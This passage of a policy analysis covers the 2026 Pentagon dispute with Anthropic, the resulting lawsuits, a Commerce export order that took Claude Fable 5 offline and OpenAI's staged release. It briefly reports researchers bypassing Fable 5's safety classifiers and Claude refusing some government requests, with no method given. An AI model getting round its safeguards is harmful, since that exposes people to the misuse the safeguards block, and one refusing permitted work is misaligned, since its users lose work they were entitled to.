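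A lab can't be sure that an export will go ahead just because it falls outside the 40 entries. Beijing reversed the sale of Manus before any of the new rules existed, using a different law. Under the Foreign Trade Law, the Commerce Ministry can also temporarily restrict a technology that isn't in the catalogue, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

Beijing has so far shown strong power to block companies and technology from leaving China. The first disputed licences will be more revealing than the draft. If officials refused a licence because a model could help attackers, that would fit the ministry's stated purpose. If they granted one only after a lab agreed to change its research plans or share its methods with a competitor, they would be using export law to direct the lab.

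## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to end all the company's federal work and to cut it off from every business that supplies the military. The department also had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the dispute is a good test of whether American labs act as a bloc when the government badly wants something.

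### The 2025 contracts

The Pentagon awarded OpenAI an AI contract in June 2025 and made similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. It could spend up to $200 million under each, but it committed only about $2 million when it announced OpenAI's contract. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

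Anthropic would therefore have received at most about $100 million a year. In February 2026 it said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the contract would have provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and Google's parent company takes in $100 million every two or three hours. Only xAI, which reportedly had revenue of about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, was small enough for the money to matter much.

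The Pentagon used Claude more than these sums suggest. US defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Military contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

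Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which extended the demand to all the labs.

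Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore not settle its concern.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within limits set by Congress and the courts. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to bar, but officials objected to a supplier having the final say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant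 this as flexibility, but an officer could reasonably see it as a veto during an operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

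### The directives and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a cloud company with a navy contract from hosting Claude for a bank.

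Both men gave these orders on social media, and agencies began to comply the same day. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, removed it from a shared AI platform. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing written during the litigation, noted that the administration had issued no government-wide instructions for carrying out the president's order. Like the Chinese companies told in meetings not to buy Nvidia chips, the agencies acted without a published rule, though Trump's order was public.

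Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each under a different law. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government had never before publicly designated an American company under the 2010 law, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*.

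The designation under the 2010 law was based on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Yet on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

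### Two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It challenged the designation under the 2010 law before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. A challenge under the 2018 act goes straight to a federal appeals court, so Anthropic filed the other case in the D.C. Circuit.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
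|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures challenged | Trump's ban; Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Early ruling | 26 March: measures blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
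| Next step | Pentagon's appeal against the March order on hold, as of August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in mid-November |

In her March injunction, Lin (2026) restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the president's post. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it could still switch suppliers by lawful means. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it had dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

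### Judge Lin's findings

Lin's August ruling was a summary judgment, a decision on the written record without a trial. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by punishing the company without first giving it notice and a chance to respond.

Her view of the technology mattered a great deal. Anthropic's evidence, which no one contradicted, showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. In court the government stopped pressing the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future model.

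The District Court found that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a company openly arguing over contract terms does not fit that description. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government conceded that he had no legal authority for his order to contractors.

The government's main answer on free speech was that it had acted against Anthropic because the company refused a contract term. If speech had been the reason, it argued, the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statement. Lin instead thought the record showed officials punishing Anthropic in public while being ready to make a quiet deal afterwards. She also noted that they were still talking to the company about Mythos, its model with strong cyber capabilities, which made little sense if they thought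 the company was a saboteur.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on one of its claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### Judge Katsas's opinion and Judge Henderson's dissent

The appeals court was more cautious from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to the company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

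On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. His argument, as described by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, is that a lab can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it, so the risk exists even if Anthropic has no remote access to the model. Claude had refused some requests from government users. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

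Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

He rejected the free-speech claim because he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, regardless of what the company had said about AI policy. He also thought the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly, since it had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest both.

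Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She believed that Congress had passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

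On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why the courts disagreed

Neither court had to follow the other, and they applied different laws. The 2010 law requires a risk from "an adversary", a term that is hard to apply to a supplier the Pentagon had cleared to handle top secrets. The 2018 act refers to "any person", which is broader. Lin also had to rule on a government-wide ban and an order to contractors that officials could not defend, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion.

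But the judges also disagreed about facts. Lin treated the usage limits as purely contractual and found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on Pentagon systems. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce contractual restrictions through training. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon's case in Washington depends heavily on which one is right.

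Katsas is right that a lab can shape a model's refusals before delivery, so some danger remains even without a remote switch. Testing before deployment reduces the risk but can't cover every situation in a war. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Other labs also train their models to refuse requests, which weakens this argument. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. One set of refusals it cited occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in Lin's record showed that the CDC suspected bad faith. In Lin's account, the overseas operation is even weaker evidence. An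 Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it, but the company did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

The strongest reason for treating Anthropic differently is that it had insisted on limits and might be tempted to build them into a later model. The government relied on that fear in San Francisco. But if Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have removed the risk. This makes it harder to explain the designation as a response to a rejected clause.

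### What exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's biggest potential loss was business from other companies. It told the court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

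These were mostly forecasts, and Lin's injunction stopped the harshest measures after four weeks. The government cited press reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her order was already protecting the company by then. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions, according to Reuters, but nobody has published accounts that separate those losses from the rest of its business.

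The Pentagon kept moving to other suppliers throughout the litigation. MeriTalk reports that in June Michael said the transition was about two-thirds complete, and that defence bodies and contractors had until 29 September to remove Anthropic's software. In August Lin set aside the bans at eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the GSA. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but an arms manufacturer can still use Claude for business unrelated to its Pentagon work.

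Other parts of the government continued to work with Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos and gave government partners access to it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. Anthropic kept its two limits despite the exclusion.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

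According to news reports in late February, xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on the night of 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal respected the same two concerns, domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes, but it cited existing laws and Pentagon policies that restrict surveillance and require human control over some weapons. OpenAI said that running the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems and keeping engineers with security clearances involved would provide further protection. After criticism, it announced an amendment in early March that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

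Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost a major customer, so his claim calls for caution. But he had identified a real difference between the deals. OpenAI's published terms on autonomous weapons largely followed the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the policy changed.

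In April, The Information reported that Google had also signed a classified agreement, allowing its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. By June, according to Michael, the Pentagon was installing OpenAI's and Google's models across its classified networks with minimal disruption. He had been responsible for the change, so he had reason to present it as smooth.

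The three companies therefore gave the Pentagon what it wanted most, the final decision on lawful uses, though OpenAI and Google obtained some wording about the same fears. None is known to have been legally ordered to agree. They also had commercial reasons to do so, since classified work can lead to larger contracts and Anthropic's departure left an opening for competitors.

### Who backed Anthropic in court

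Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage open discussion of the technology's risks. Some of them worked for companies that were taking over Anthropic's business with the Pentagon.

No rival lab filed in its own name in Washington. In March, Microsoft, which sells access to Claude and also develops its own models, backed Anthropic's request for emergency relief in San Francisco. Other companies supported Anthropic through their lobby groups. Four technology associations filed the Industry Trade Associations (2026) brief, and Google is a member of one of them. Trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

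Groups and individuals outside the industry also supported Anthropic. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free-speech group, filed a brief jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and others. In Washington, 149 former judges, former military service secretaries and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs for Anthropic. The docket lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

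### A bloc or a willing replacement

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause, while xAI and OpenAI accepted it within days of the deadline, and their employees publicly disagreed with their managers. The government wanted the same term from every supplier, but a lab could avoid it by giving up the sale.

Hegseth's order to contractors went well beyond a buyer's ordinary power, because it would have punished Anthropic in markets where the Pentagon was not the customer. A court blocked the order within a month, which is fast by legal standards, so refusing the Pentagon did Anthropic far less harm than it might have. A Chinese lab that defied an order from state security would have no comparable court to turn to.

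The threat may still have influenced other companies. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably as a warning to other AI companies and defence contractors. Google reportedly signed two months after Anthropic was threatened. But Google had been rebuilding its defence business for years and might have signed anyway, so its decision alone is not enough to tell whether the threat or the business was the stronger motive.

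Because other labs were willing to supply the Pentagon, it never had to find out whether it could force Anthropic to provide Claude without limits. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act on 24 February, but according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the 27th. If all four labs had refused, officials would have had to compromise, do without the best models or try to force the labs to comply. That would have tested the government's power to direct labs much more than a dispute in which it could replace one supplier with another.

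If the September ruling stands, refusing will also be riskier for the labs that replaced Anthropic. A lab that insists on a new limit when its Pentagon contract comes up for renewal could lose both that contract and its work for the Pentagon's contractors.

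## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Within hours, nobody could use them. Commerce used its power over exports, which affected Anthropic's sales to everyone, whereas the Pentagon had mainly used its power as a customer.

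### From launch to return

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Small AI systems called classifiers kept it from answering risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology, and an older model answered them instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend computer systems. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos models through the programme (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

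At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to send either model to any country or to give it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and kept its older ones running.

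Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

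### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that people sign up for a chatbot with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian student in Boston, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees.

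Lutnick did not literally order a worldwide shutdown, because a company that already held proof of every user's citizenship could have kept serving Americans. But Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It also faced criminal penalties, so guessing which of its users were American would have been reckless. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that switching the models off may also have served a political purpose, presumably by giving American customers a reason to complain.

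The same problem affected Mythos 5, although Anthropic knew which organisations were using it. Most large companies employ foreigners, and Anthropic could not tell which employee was using the model. Lutnick's letter of 26 June solved this by expressly allowing foreign employees of Anthropic and of approved organisations to use it.

### The legal route

Commerce built the order from five pieces of export law:

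1. *The statute.* The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.
2. *The power over new technology.* A provision of that act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
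3. *The regulation.* Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations restricts exports to military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. Paragraph (b) lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a further restriction by notifying a company individually.
4. *The is-informed letter.* This is the individual notice. It tells one company, in confidence, that a named export now needs a licence. It takes effect without public consultation.
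5. *The deemed-export rule.* Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave controlled model weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law would treat them as sent to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, which called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. A chip company that gets such a letter loses some customers, but Anthropic was barred from serving anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including people in allied countries.

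The regulation was an odd basis for so broad an order. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, notes that section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, and that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. According to Reuters, he wrote that there was a risk that military-intelligence users would obtain them. The government could argue that a narrower ban would fail because a Chinese or Russian agent would claim another nationality, but that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a foreign spy might find useful.

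### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The hardest legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question and a server in the United States sends back an answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers and access to it. He wrote the Lawfare article three days after the order, before the text of Lutnick's letter was public.

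Model weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. But when a customer uses the chatbot, the weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. A control on weights alone would therefore not affect ordinary users, and would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep the company's own researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

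It is harder to determine whether export controls cover the models' answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But the Harvard essay says that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to make.

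Anthropic understood the order to cover access, but export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law already covered it.

The Harvard Law Review essay makes the fuller case against Commerce. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item or merely having potential access to technology is not necessarily a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

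Commerce's best argument is that distillation may make access to a model nearly as good as a transfer. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of distilling its models. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's readable source code from object code, the version that a computer runs. This is possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. Even if distillation is a stronger argument than that comparison suggests, it supports limiting suspicious bulk use much more than banning a single conversation.

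Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely available. Commerce had few better options. It could not simply use a control list, because in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put some model weights on one. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services for Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers.

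A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so a judge had much less reason to decide whether the order was lawful. Anthropic had complied with the order and negotiated. In its dispute with the Pentagon, it had waited four weeks for an injunction, which is longer than this order lasted. The government could therefore use a doubtful legal theory to take a product off the market and get concessions before a court was likely to rule.

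### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the discovery was and whether the company had a fair chance to respond.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side. He said a "highly credible" partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a bypass that amounted to making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety.

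Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the order. The company said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch.

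On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model it tested could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but the open letter shows that many outside specialists also thought the government had overreacted. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers who could switch to another model.

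Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the control. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) says a government might control a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do, or simply because it has a dangerous ability. The first approach favours Anthropic. He thinks the second deserves more respect than its critics give it, since a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But nearly every advanced model has some sensitive ability, so the second approach could subject most of the industry to controls, whereas Commerce applied its order to only one company.

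Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That concern would fit a regulation about foreign military intelligence much better than a software bypass does. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

The two sides' timelines are hard to compare. The person close to Anthropic said the administration contacted the company on Friday 12 June, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, and Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a request, the company had only hours to consider it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but gives no dates for those requests.

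### An order without interagency review

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology.

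Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter. This explains the procedure for the letter, but not why Commerce could also use section 4817 without the process the members had asked about.

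Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", but would not say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the White House, as The Wall Street Journal reported. He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks and said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Yet Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. No assessment from before 12 June is known to have been published, though one could settle much of the argument.

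Critics of the order included people who want little regulation of AI. R Street noted that President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary system for testing models before release, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Commerce required a licence ten days later. Just Security observed that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have no option but to issue private, one-off orders.

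Anthropic objected to the procedure more than to the power. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process, set by statute and based on technical facts. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days earlier.

The order resembled Beijing's chip guidance in some ways. Officials gave one company a private instruction with little explanation, and they could change it at will. But Lutnick put his instruction in writing and cited laws to justify it. That gave members of Congress something specific to question and let an outside company challenge the order in court, though neither effort moved fast enough to end it.

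### What Anthropic did to regain access

Lutnick attached conditions to the partial relief he granted on 26 June. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. According to Bove, the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Other organisations still could not use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

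The final letter, on 30 June, recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that Commerce might restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

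Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When a request is blocked, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8.

The promises went further than the fix. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic said it would:

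- give government testers earlier and wider access before release, with its own technical staff to help them;
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication;
- set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing for government research;
- help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Officials could have used such a scale to compare the Fable bypass with similar ones in other companies' models.

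The new classifier is the best evidence that the government directed Anthropic rather than just stopping it. According to the administration, Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. After the order, Anthropic still considered the bypass minor, but it made Fable 5 less convenient for programmers in order to block the bypass. Anthropic's promises are weaker evidence, because it had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years and had its own reasons to want common standards. But some of the promises, such as providing computing for government research, look like concessions made to get the models back.

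Anthropic could have refused and left the two models offline while it sold its older ones, but that would have been expensive for a company competing with OpenAI and preparing to go public. Chinese officials apply the same kind of pressure when they withhold a chatbot's registration until its answers satisfy them. But the change to Fable 5 was narrow, and U.S. officials are not known to have asked Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in exchange for relief from the order.

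The government kept some influence after Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on which additional Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, would get Mythos 5. In September Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He may have been referring to more than the Fable order.

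### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI had planned a broad release of its GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which is Sol. Instead, it began a limited preview on 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial relief. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was doing so at the government's request and had shared the participants' identities with officials. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

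| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Licence requirement backed by criminal and civil penalties | Request; no known legal order |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Access during the restriction | None for two weeks, then Mythos 5 for the approved list | About 20 organisations |
| General release | Fable 5 on 1 July | 9 July |
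| Known changes | New classifier; promises on testing and reporting | "Many changes", not specified |

Accounts differ on how voluntary OpenAI's decision was. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. According to Techopedia, Lutnick reportedly phoned OpenAI's Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after CAISI tested the models and OpenAI's experts met officials in Washington. A White House official disputed this, saying the government neither required nor granted such permission and release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

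The official was right that the executive order of 2 June required no permission. But OpenAI was negotiating while the best public model from Anthropic, its closest rival, was offline under a Commerce order, and OpenAI called the limited preview the strongest path to a wider release. At the July hearing, Kessler was asked how the government could get the next lab to cooperate. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The order to Anthropic therefore probably put more pressure on other labs to comply with later requests, although nobody has shown that it was the main reason for OpenAI's decision.

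OpenAI may have changed the models as well as delayed them. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman described the talks with officials as collaborative and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after them. He also praised the government's technical ability. We don't know what changed, so we can't tell whether officials imposed something OpenAI disliked or found faults it was glad to fix.

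Meta and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, but the administration is not known to have asked either for a staged release. Axios described both companies as trying to catch up with the leaders, so officials may have worried less about what these models could do. They may also have been deciding case by case.

For a few days in late June, the two leading American labs both limited their most powerful models to organisations that officials had approved. A foreign customer who had bought from both to avoid depending on one could have lost access to the newest models of each. But the government secured these limits by holding products back, in separate talks with each company. Neither lab had to share its model with the other or build anything for a common project, and in July they went back to competing for the same customers.

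## US emergency powers and compelled cooperation

In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic to change Fable 5 by barring foreigners from using it. To make a lab do work it had refused outright, the government would need a law that lets it give orders. The closest it has is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use on Anthropic in February. Surveillance law is narrower, but the government uses it constantly to make American communications companies secretly hand over foreigners' messages.

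### The parts of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) at the start of the Korean War with seven titles, each granting a set of powers. In 1953 it let four of them expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the three titles that remain, Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. Titles I and VII contain the powers most relevant to an AI lab.

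| Provision | What the government can do | Use on AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priorities | Make a company accept its order and fill it before others | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
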